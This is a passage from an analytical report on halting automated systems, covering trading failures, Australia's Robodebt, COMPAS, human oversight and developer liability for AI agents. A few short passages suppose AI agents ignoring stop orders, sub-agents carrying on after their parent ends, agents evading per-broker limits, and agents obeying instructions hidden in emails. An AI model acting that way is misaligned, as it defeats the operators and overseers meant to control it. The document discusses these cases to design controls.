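Knight had no adequate pre-trade limit on the orders leaving SMARS, the last program before the market. Its checks came earlier in the chain, but the fault arose in SMARS itself. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. The SEC also points to a simpler control that Knight lacked, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

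The other layers would have done less. Most of the damage came from completed trades, which a firm can't cancel, and SMARS would have replaced any open orders that Knight withdrew. Knight was buying 80 stocks and selling 74 others, and a halt based on a share index is badly suited to that pattern, even though the prices of 37 of these stocks moved by more than 10%.

A US rule had already required the missing limits for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate which, through a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a system left running on test data lost it nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that system without checking whether others could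 send bad orders. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. A test that deliberately fed SMARS a runaway order would have been more useful than the certificate, because it would have shown whether anything blocked the order.

### Five seconds in May 2010

Limits at each firm may not prevent a market fall when many firms are selling. On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the flash crash, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. According to the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500.

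The fund company used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even when the extra volume came from traders who would soon sell again. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy and quickly resell never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell.

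By 2:45:28, buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It activates when waiting orders would trigger one another and move the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. Trading then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level.

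CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and the market might have recovered anyway, but the timing supports the claim. The pause didn't stop the selling program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program ran until 2:51 and made more than half of its sales after the low point. If the pause worked, it did so by giving other people time to buy.

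CME Group also disputes the fund company's part in the crash, noting that the company made less than 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall. The program's earlier sales may still have contributed by using up the willing buyers. But its small share of sales in those final minutes suggests that switching it off at 2:42 might have been too late to prevent the crash.

The pause applied only to the futures. More than 20,000 trades in shares and funds, many of them for small investors, went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses in every market, and price bands on individual shares now provide much of the protection that was missing.

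### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but made an input error that created one worth $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to an algorithm that was to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives $196 billion rather than $189 billion. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Several European share indices dropped for a few minutes.

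Citigroup's 711 warnings to the trader all appeared in one pop-up window, which displayed 18 at a time. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed the rest without having to scroll through them. A hard block on the basket's total value would have rejected the entire basket, but only Citigroup's New York desk had one, and its London desk didn't. Citigroup later cut its per-share limit from $2 billion to $250 million.

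The monitoring teams also missed alerts. One team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and another team, covering for colleagues on leave, failed to react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

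The power to cancel orders is most useful when something has already slowed their release. Cancellation worked much better here than it could have at Knight because the algorithm released its orders gradually, so more than 99% of the $189 billion was still unsold when the trader intervened.

A person was in charge of the order and approved it, so a firm that adds approval prompts to its AI agent still needs some limits that no operator can override.

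### China's four-day circuit breaker

Stopping a market can also make matters worse. At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved 7% (BOFIT, a Bank of Finland institute, 2016).

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% and trading halted. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before a second halt locked them in, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Volumes rose to their highest of the day, and the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes. On 5 January, Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* quoted the securities regulator defending the circuit breaker and asking for time for the market to adapt. On 7 January the market closed after 13 minutes,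 and the authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The regulator said that the mechanism had amplified volatility.

Economists call the suspected cause a magnet effect. An investor who fears being unable to sell for the rest of the day will sell now, even at a poor price, and this pushes the index closer to the limit. China's thresholds gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly, because after the first halt a further fall of two percentage points closed the market. In the United States, the market closes only after a further fall of 13 points, with another 15-minute halt in between. BOFIT adds that China's rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone.

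It is less clear whether the approaching halt sped up the selling. A market that has just fallen 5% on bad news may well fall another 2% even without a halt approaching. Later research on intraday trading data did not find the magnet effect that critics had claimed, but the breaker closed the market on only two days, which is very little evidence for either side. Either way, the case against such closely spaced thresholds still holds, because a breaker that closes the market on an ordinary bad day keeps people from trading for little benefit.

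### What changes with AI agents

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that this could change quickly, and that the question would then be whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain what the agents do. She suggested exploring guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

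The Bank is studying this idea and hasn't proposed a rule. It is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which many traders buy or sell together. Breeden had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in her April *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

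Limits at individual firms can't prevent herding. Suppose 200 firms use agents built on the same model, each with permission to sell $50 million of shares. If one piece of news leads all of them to sell, they sell $10 billion, more than twice as much as the fund company in 2010, and no firm exceeds its limit. Under Article 12 each firm can trace an order to its own algorithm, but the firms and the exchange may not know that the 200 algorithms share a model. Regulators could require firms to record the underlying model with each order, so that investigators could at least identify the shared model afterwards.

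Halts matter more in such a market, but they may work less well. A pause helps if someone is willing to buy when it ends, as in 2010. If much of the market consists of agents that have read the same news and drawn the same conclusion, a 15-minute pause may bring no new buyers. Agents would also know the thresholds, and some might sell at 6% down rather than wait for the halt at 7%. That could produce a magnet effect, even if Chinese investors' selling in 2016 did not.

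Another drawback of a kill switch for every agent built on one faulty model is that it would remove buyers as well as sellers, and the market ran short of buyers in 2010. A brief pause in all trading, during which firms can withdraw agents they suspect, seems a safer first step.

AI agents may also change their strategies. Power Peg repeated the same mistake, whereas an agent may behave differently after its developer updates the model or after it reads something new. A firm's pre-launch tests will then go out of date sooner. Pre-trade limits stay useful for longer, because a cap on the value of orders works whatever strategy produced them.

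An agent could still exceed any one broker's limit by trading through several brokers, because each applies its limit separately. An agent with accounts at five brokers, each with a limit of $10 million, can build up a $50 million position that no broker has agreed to. The firm that deploys the agent therefore needs its own limit across all its brokers.

Stopping an agent also leaves its owner with whatever it has bought or sold. Knight's positions continued to gain or lose value after SMARS had stopped. The danger is greater when a stop separates two trades that were meant to be made together. In May 2018 Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The stop was the exchange's size limit, which blocked both orders. Staff split up the purchase and got two million shares through before the close, but didn't see that the sale had failed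 too. The lone purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

Cancelling every order at once can leave half of a paired trade open in the same way, so a trading firm often needs a controlled stop that completes the pair or closes the position first. The firm also needs an up-to-date list of open positions and a trader with the authority to close them. The trader may have to close them slowly, because selling $3.5 billion of shares in a few minutes would drive down their prices and add to the loss.

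## Stopping automated decisions in public administration

A government agency may have an incentive to keep running a program that wrongly demands money from the public, because the mistakes appear in its budget as savings. Knight Capital, by contrast, had a strong incentive to stop its trading program because the firm itself bore the losses.

People affected by a government agency's automated decisions can't leave the way a careless bank's customers can. Someone on unemployment benefit, for example, can't take their claim to another government. Each loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and the people affected don't know one another. Anyone who complains usually has to start with the agency that runs the system, and often only that agency can see how many others have the same complaint. Australia's Robodebt scheme had all of these problems and produced unlawful debts for more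 than four years.

### How averaging produced debts

Australia calculates welfare payments from what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures from employers. The Robodebt program compared the two sets of records. If they didn't match, the Department of Human Services wrote to ask the person for an explanation. If the person didn't supply fortnightly earnings, the program spread the annual income evenly over the year and recalculated each past payment.

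Suppose, with simplified figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A student is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income and receives A$500 each time. The student then works for the other 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and claims nothing. The year's income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. For each fortnight on benefit, the program would calculate an entitlement of

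500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75

and conclude that the department had paid A$425 too much. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,525, although the student owes nothing. The same calculation would be right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

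Before Robodebt, staff rarely averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that earnings were steady. Robodebt made averaging routine and left recipients to prove the results wrong. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients didn't respond to the department.

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, and that several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them. Counts of those affected range from 433,000, in The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023), to more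 than 500,000, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### Who knew, and what they could do

Officials had strong evidence against averaging before the Robodebt scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that in 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the relevant law, gave legal advice that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with it. In the same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. Officials then removed any explicit mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet.

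The table, based on the same summary, shows how the evidence and the power to act were spread once the scheme was running.

| Who | What they could see | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Their own letter and debt | Send payslips or ask for a review | Many paid |
| Frontline staff | Many doubtful debts | Tell their managers | One compliance officer raised concerns in early 2016 and wrote to the department's head in January 2017, without success |
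| Tribunal members | One case at a time | Set aside one debt | The department complied case by case and kept averaging |
| The Ombudsman | What the departments disclosed | Investigate and recommend | Officials at first withheld the 2014 advice, then misrepresented it |
| Senior officials | Legal advice, test results and rulings | Get a firm legal opinion and recommend a halt | They left critical advice in draft for more than a year |
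| Ministers | Complaints, press reports and briefings | Order a halt or ask Cabinet for one | They adjusted the scheme and defended it |

Robodebt was therefore observable, but mainly to people who couldn't stop it or didn't want to. Interrupting it was easy. The department knew how to turn off averaging, since it did so from February to August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but not finished their review.

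The scheme failed on governability. The government had budgeted for it to save A$4.8 billion, and the minister in charge in 2017 believed that Cabinet's decision bound him. Outsiders could investigate or criticise the scheme but couldn't order a halt. The gap was institutional rather than technical, as it mostly was for economic harm in Perez's incident study. The scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million.

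### What finally stopped it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it, which the Royal Commission concluded was an attempt to avoid a ruling on averaging. The Ombudsman was also preparing a report that discussed whether the scheme was legal. The department's head told him that its legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the discussion of legality. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised the department that Masterton had good prospects of winning.

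The department then took five months to put the question to the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal matters. His opinion against averaging arrived on 24 September. The minister learned of it on 29 October, instructed the department to stop on 8 November and announced the change on 19 November.

A second recipient, Deanna Amato, had gone to court in June. Later in November, with the government's consent, the court ordered in her case that averaged income data alone could not establish a debt, according to a Senate committee report that barnoldlaw (2022) quotes. The government had already stopped averaging before this order, so the Prime Minister of Australia's statement that the scheme ended in 2020, after the court had found it unlawful, is true only of its formal closure on 30 June 2020. The lawsuits worked mainly by forcing the government to get a firm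 answer to a question its own lawyers had raised in 2014.

### What carries over to AI

Robodebt was simple automation. Its central step was to average income by division, and it neither learned from data nor chose its own actions. Because of this, one worked example can show why the method fails for people with irregular earnings, and a court could rule on it for everyone at once. An AI model may treat two similar claimants differently for reasons nobody can state, and a court would then have no single rule to strike down.

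Officials can still look for errors by checking a random sample of decisions by hand. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With Robodebt's 95% error rate, checking a single case would probably have been enough to raise the alarm. If an AI system gets 5% of cases wrong, staff need to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Errors concentrated in a small group are harder to find. Suppose a system makes errors only for migrants with foreign payslips, who make up 2% of claimants, and gets half of their cases wrong. To have the same chance of finding an error, staff would need to check 299 cases drawn from all claimants, but only five drawn from that group. They can target the group only if someone suspects it is at risk, which is a good reason to listen to the staff who answer calls from its members.

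The institutional problems carry over more directly to AI agents. An agency could use one to treat silence as agreement, count disputed debts as savings and leave unfavourable legal advice in draft, and it could do so faster and with more convincing letters.

### A score that only advises

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. Some American judges see its scores when they decide on bail or a sentence. COMPAS formally has no operational authority, because the judge makes the decision.

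In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores, provided that the scores didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about their limitations. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) calls this reasoning circular. Showing judges a score is pointless if it may not change any sentence, and it can improve sentencing only by changing some. This dilemma is slightly too simple, because a witness can influence a verdict without determining it, and the court's remark about Loomis's own sentence concerned whether the score had harmed him. But Green also cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk.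 People often don't notice this effect, so a judge who sincerely reports that the score made no difference may be wrong.

Anyone with Amato's payslips could redo the department's calculation, but Loomis couldn't check his risk score because the COMPAS formula is a trade secret. Rost cites research that found COMPAS only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found Black defendants nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. There is no systematic way to report or investigate such errors.

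No one can switch COMPAS off nationally because each state decides for itself, whereas a single minister's instruction ended Robodebt for everyone. Several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn tools of this kind. State-by-state control limits how far one bad tool can spread, but a defendant in one state doesn't benefit when another state finds a fault.

### Whether a person in the loop helps

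Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". These policies rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, as does the EU AI Act's requirement for a human overseer.

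Green argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. Giving employees discretion to overrule an algorithm doesn't reliably help, because people are bad at telling when it is wrong. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and their decisions to overrule are harsher when the defendant is Black. Explanations can increase trust in incorrect advice, and training reduces people's tendency to defer to a machine but doesn't remove it.

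A nominal human check also shifts blame from the system to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Robodebt supports Green's argument. In early 2017 the minister added a manual step before the program could calculate a debt by averaging. The department still used averaging for 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. An employee who carried out that step perfectly would still have produced an unlawful debt, because the rule itself was at fault.

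Green also reports some evidence in favour of human oversight. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. People also use an algorithm's advice better if they have to record their own judgement before they see it. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but doubts that it would remove the problem, because agencies adopt algorithms to outperform the same people they ask to check them.

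The studies mostly measure whether a person corrects individual decisions. A person who does this poorly can still notice that something is wrong with the whole system, as Robodebt's frontline staff did, but those staff had no way to force a response to their warnings. An agency could require a pause and an outside review once a set number of staff have independently raised warnings, much as two employees together could stop the building firm's agent.

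Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human check works, and to win public approval before using it. Robodebt did go through an approval process, but the process was secret and relied on a misleading description. Publishing the justification would have given outside lawyers the chance to find the legal problem in 2015. Review before use wouldn't help with an AI system that goes wrong only after approval.

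### Rules for governments' own AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to "safely discontinue" any use of "high-impact" AI that doesn't follow its minimum practices. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use and an impact assessment. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* also lists human oversight and a remedy or appeal for people affected. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the practices, and PolicyRisk listed the memorandum as still in force in May 2026.

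Under the memorandum, a system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, which avoids one weakness that Green identified. But an agency can argue that a score merely informs its decisions and isn't a principal basis for them. Limited pilots and intelligence agencies are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

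The agency that runs the system therefore also decides whether to stop it, and the budget office can ask for its records. The memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant couldn't sue simply because an agency had kept using a non-compliant system. The memorandum might not have covered Robodebt, because a program that divides by a fixed number barely counts as AI.

Some governments want to delegate more decisions to AI. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised that it would make tenders free of corruption. It is unclear how much Diella decides on its own. If it did award contracts, a losing bidder would need to know which official could suspend the award, because a parliament or court can't hold an AI system accountable.

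### Appeals and halts

Governments often point to the right of appeal as the safeguard against a wrong automated decision. On appeal, a tribunal can hear facts that no program has, and it can cancel one wrong debt while leaving the correct ones in place.

Robodebt's victims could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* states that the Royal Commission counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. The tribunal therefore rejected averaging in about four out of five of these cases, but 424 decisions is roughly one for every thousand people affected.

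On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged data could not legally prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt in that case from real fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, but the department kept averaging other recipients' data for another 32 months. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so other recipients couldn't cite them. An appeal could have led to a public ruling, which gave the department a reason not to appeal.

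The New Daily reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch hadn't read Carney's decision, and told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Even if the staff didn't have time to read them all, a tally of the reasons for each defeat would have shown the pattern.

Carney told ABC News (2023) that Robodebt might have harmed only a few hundred people if the department had acted on his decisions. That estimate is probably too low, because the scheme had been running for 20 months when he first ruled, but stopping it then would still have spared a great many people. The Royal Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

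The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions and that agencies report them to senior officials. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Services Australia, the department's successor, reports that the government has accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. These measures would make a systematic error much easier to see. But the proposed body would have no power to halt a system, and senior officials involved in Robodebt already knew enough to act.

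A stronger rule would require an agency to suspend a method for everyone if a tribunal had rejected it five times and the agency hadn't appealed. The suspension would last until a court approved the method. Carney gave his fifth ruling against averaging in September 2017, so this rule would have stopped averaging 26 months earlier. An agency that thought the tribunal was wrong could keep using the method by appealing, which would produce the public ruling that Robodebt's officials avoided. A mistaken halt would cost the government little. Robodebt raised about A$33 million in debts a month, so a three-month pause would have delayed claims of about A$100 million, which the government could still have pursued if it won.

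The rule for stopping an automated system has to depend on what the system does. When an agency stops raising debts, people keep their money while a court decides. Stopping automated payment suspensions likewise lets people keep receiving money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* criticised the continued use of these suspensions after Robodebt. Stopping a system that pays benefits could leave people unable to buy food, so the agency should keep paying each person the last amount that staff had confirmed and correct any difference later.

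## How security practice moves the cost of failure to developers

Knight Capital paid for its own lack of limits, but much of the cost of the Australian government's Robodebt scheme fell on people who had no part in designing it. The developer of an AI agent is often closer to the government's position than to Knight's, because most of the money the agent can lose belongs to others.

One remedy is to make developers pay for failures they could have prevented. The case for it has four premises:

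1. A firm pays for prevention only up to the loss it expects to bear.
2. Developers can often prevent failures more cheaply than anyone else.
3. Security practice makes failures visible, attributable and costly to the developer.
4. Law, contract and insurance then make the developer pay.

If all four hold, developers will build good stop mechanisms because it saves them money. Each has exceptions that affect how to write the rules.

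### What a stop mechanism is worth to its developer

Suppose a stop mechanism costs €100,000 and cuts the chance of a €10 million loss from 4% to 1%. On average it saves

(0.04 − 0.01) × €10,000,000 = €300,000

so it is well worth building. But the developer compares the cost with its own share of the saving. If it bears a fifth of the losses, it spends €100,000 to save €60,000. A developer that bears less than a third of the losses will not build the mechanism.

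The developer's share of the loss depends on evidence as well as law. Suppose investigators trace half of all failures to the developer, and courts assign it 60% of the loss in those cases. Its effective share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, slightly too low for it to build the mechanism. If better logs let investigators trace 80% of failures to the developer, its share would rise to 48% and it would build the mechanism, even if the law stayed the same.

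Zhang and Xu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Delegation Rights*, using an economic model of agents that work inside users' accounts. The agent's provider gains only part of the social value of reducing risk, so it spends too little on safety when others bear some of the harm. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that firms will find it in their own interest to deploy agents nobody has properly checked, because they keep the gains and spread the risk. Both works are theoretical and don't measure how much real developers underspend on safety.

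Developers also have reasons besides liability to be careful. A building firm whose agent pays invoices twice can switch to a competitor's agent and complain loudly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that market pressure does much to make developers careful when a product harms its own buyers or the losses are small. It does less to protect strangers, who aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere, or to prevent rare disasters. Trout cites research on managers who hold a post for only a few years and are judged on quarterly results, so a disaster expected once in 25 years will probably happen under someone else.

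### Who can prevent a failure most cheaply

In economics, the least-cost avoider is the party that can avoid a loss at the lowest cost. Trout sees a growing consensus among scholars, with many caveats, that for AI this party is the developer, but doesn't argue for that view.

The developer's main advantage is that it can build a control once for everybody. If 1,000 firms each spent €2,000 adding a pause function to the same agent, they would spend €2 million on something the developer could supply for €100,000. Most of them couldn't add one, because they have no access to the program.

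The main objection is that deployers set the permissions. The building firm decided that its agent could pay €5,000 without approval, and it could have asked its bank for a daily cap at almost no cost. The developer doesn't know what the firm normally spends on timber. If the developer had to cover every loss from a missing cap, the firm would have little reason to ask for one.

This is right about a good many failures, so the cheapest preventer has to be worked out for each kind.

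| Failure | Cheapest preventer | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores a stop order | Developer | A stop that works outside the agent |
| Sub-agents carry on after their parent ends | Developer | Linked sessions and tokens |
| The agent spends far more in a day than the business ever does | Deployer, if the product or bank offers a cap | A cap that fits the business |
| A cancelled token still works | Bank | Checking for cancellation before each payment |
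| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email | Nobody can fully prevent it | Better training by the developer and narrower permissions from the deployer |

Defaults complicate the table, because a permission the deployer never looked at is the developer's choice. If an agent ships with no daily cap, many deployers will leave it that way. If it ships with a cap of €1,000 and the deployer raises it to €50,000 after a clear warning, the deployer has made the decision. Courts could reasonably hold developers responsible for the settings they ship and deployers for the ones they change.

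Often both parties could have prevented the loss. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts map how developers, deployers, users and AI systems each contributed. Their method treats a system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, such as using its safety architecture to judge how much care they took. If the building firm's agent ignored a stop order and the firm had set no cap, the map would connect both failures to the same loss. This would help a judge see who did what, but the judge would still have to decide how much each party should pay.

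### Practices that put a price on flaws

Security teams have spent decades making software companies deal with flaws that mainly hurt other people. Some of their methods, such as safe defaults, prevent failures directly, while others produce evidence. For example, a tamper-proof log can show that an agent received a stop order at 12:04 and made its next payment at 12:05, which is hard for a developer to explain away.

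Outside testing produces evidence before anyone gets hurt. A developer lets specialists attack the product, and buyers can use the published results to compare it with other products. Buyers learn much less if the developer chooses what the testers may examine and can withhold their report.

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. A €5,000 bounty makes the developer pay for a flaw that might otherwise have cost it nothing until somebody exploited it. But the developer writes the rules, and could class a trick that makes an agent send money as misuse rather than a flaw, and refuse to pay for the report.

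Disclosure deadlines penalize developers who ignore a report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, informs the maker privately and normally publishes the details after 90 days, even if no repair is ready. Publication also helps attackers, so the maker has a strong reason to release a repair before the deadline. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. This is good evidence that disclosure changes what companies do, although it comes from ordinary software rather than AI systems.

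Some laws impose a duty to patch. Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027 makers must also ship products with secure default settings and repair flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The act mainly covers products that customers install or connect, so an agent that runs entirely on its developer's computers may fall outside it.

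Patching works less well on models than on ordinary programs. A programmer can often fix a faulty payment check by rewriting a few lines, but no line of code makes a model follow instructions hidden in a forged email. OpenAI has said that this problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. A duty to patch therefore best suits the software around the model, including the permission checks and stop function.

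A developer can also accept the cost by contract, through a promise to cover the customer's loss, called an indemnity. It might agree to refund any payment its agent makes more than a minute after a valid stop order. The building firm would then need only the log and the bank statement to get its money back. A large bank can demand such a clause, but a small builder usually has to accept the standard terms.

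Requirements for access to other companies' services can also put pressure on developers. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, a platform would have to admit any agent that meets verifiable requirements, such as clear authorisation from the user, revocability and auditability, and could refuse the rest. A developer that left out these features would lose business immediately, without anyone suing. In their simulations, the proposal did better than leaving the decision entirely to either platforms or users, but the numbers are illustrative.

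### When banks had to pay

Banking offers the best-known evidence that who pays for failures affects how often they happen. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, compared how countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to refund the customer unless it could prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson found that banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

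This comparison covers a few countries that differed in other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the rule. But poor records probably don't explain the result, because a bank that blames its customers for disputed withdrawals won't count those withdrawals as fraud, which would make British fraud look lower than it was.

The British rule also let banks withhold the evidence. John Munden, a police constable, complained to the Halifax Building Society about six withdrawals he said he hadn't made. A court convicted him of attempted fraud in 1994. He won his appeal two years later, after the Halifax refused to let the defence's expert, Anderson, examine its computer systems.

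Payment cards are a cleaner example, because the rule changed on a known date. Chip cards, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, had been common in Europe for years, but few American shops could read them. From 1 October 2015, the card networks put the cost of counterfeit fraud in American shops on whichever side, the issuing bank's or the shop's, hadn't adopted the chip. For example, if a bank had issued a chip card and the shop could only swipe it, the shop's side paid.

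Shops then installed chip readers in large numbers, and Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at those that had upgraded fell by about three quarters by 2018. Petrol stations, whose deadline the networks postponed to 2021, were slower to upgrade their pumps. Large data thefts from shops had also made chips more attractive, so the liability rule wasn't the only reason shops upgraded. Some of the fraud moved online, where a chip doesn't help.

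Chip and PIN left some British customers bearing fraud losses because banks treated a correct PIN as proof that the cardholder had been careless. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) showed that a thief could use a stolen card without knowing its PIN, while the bank's record indicated that the correct PIN had been entered. A new control can therefore move losses onto the weakest party if the people who run it also decide what its records prove. An agent developer could shift losses to users in the same way by treating a click on "approve" as proof that the user had checked the payment.

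Payment companies are starting to decide who bears the losses from AI agents. In April 2026, American Express made a liability commitment covering purchases by agents. If others follow, card networks may set the liability terms for agents' shopping mistakes before legislatures do.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes closest to a general rule that developers pay. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI and software that customers use over the internet. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

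Several provisions increase the developer's share of the loss. A developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. It remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, or that persist because it failed to supply a necessary security update. If it defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a company that behaved as the Halifax did would risk losing the case. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

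However, the directive allows only people to claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data that they didn't use for work. If an agent overheats an oven and burns down a family's kitchen, or deletes the family's photographs, the family can claim from the developer. The building firm can't claim for €370,000 in duplicate payments, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. A job applicant whom an agent rejects because of age can't claim under the directive, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage.

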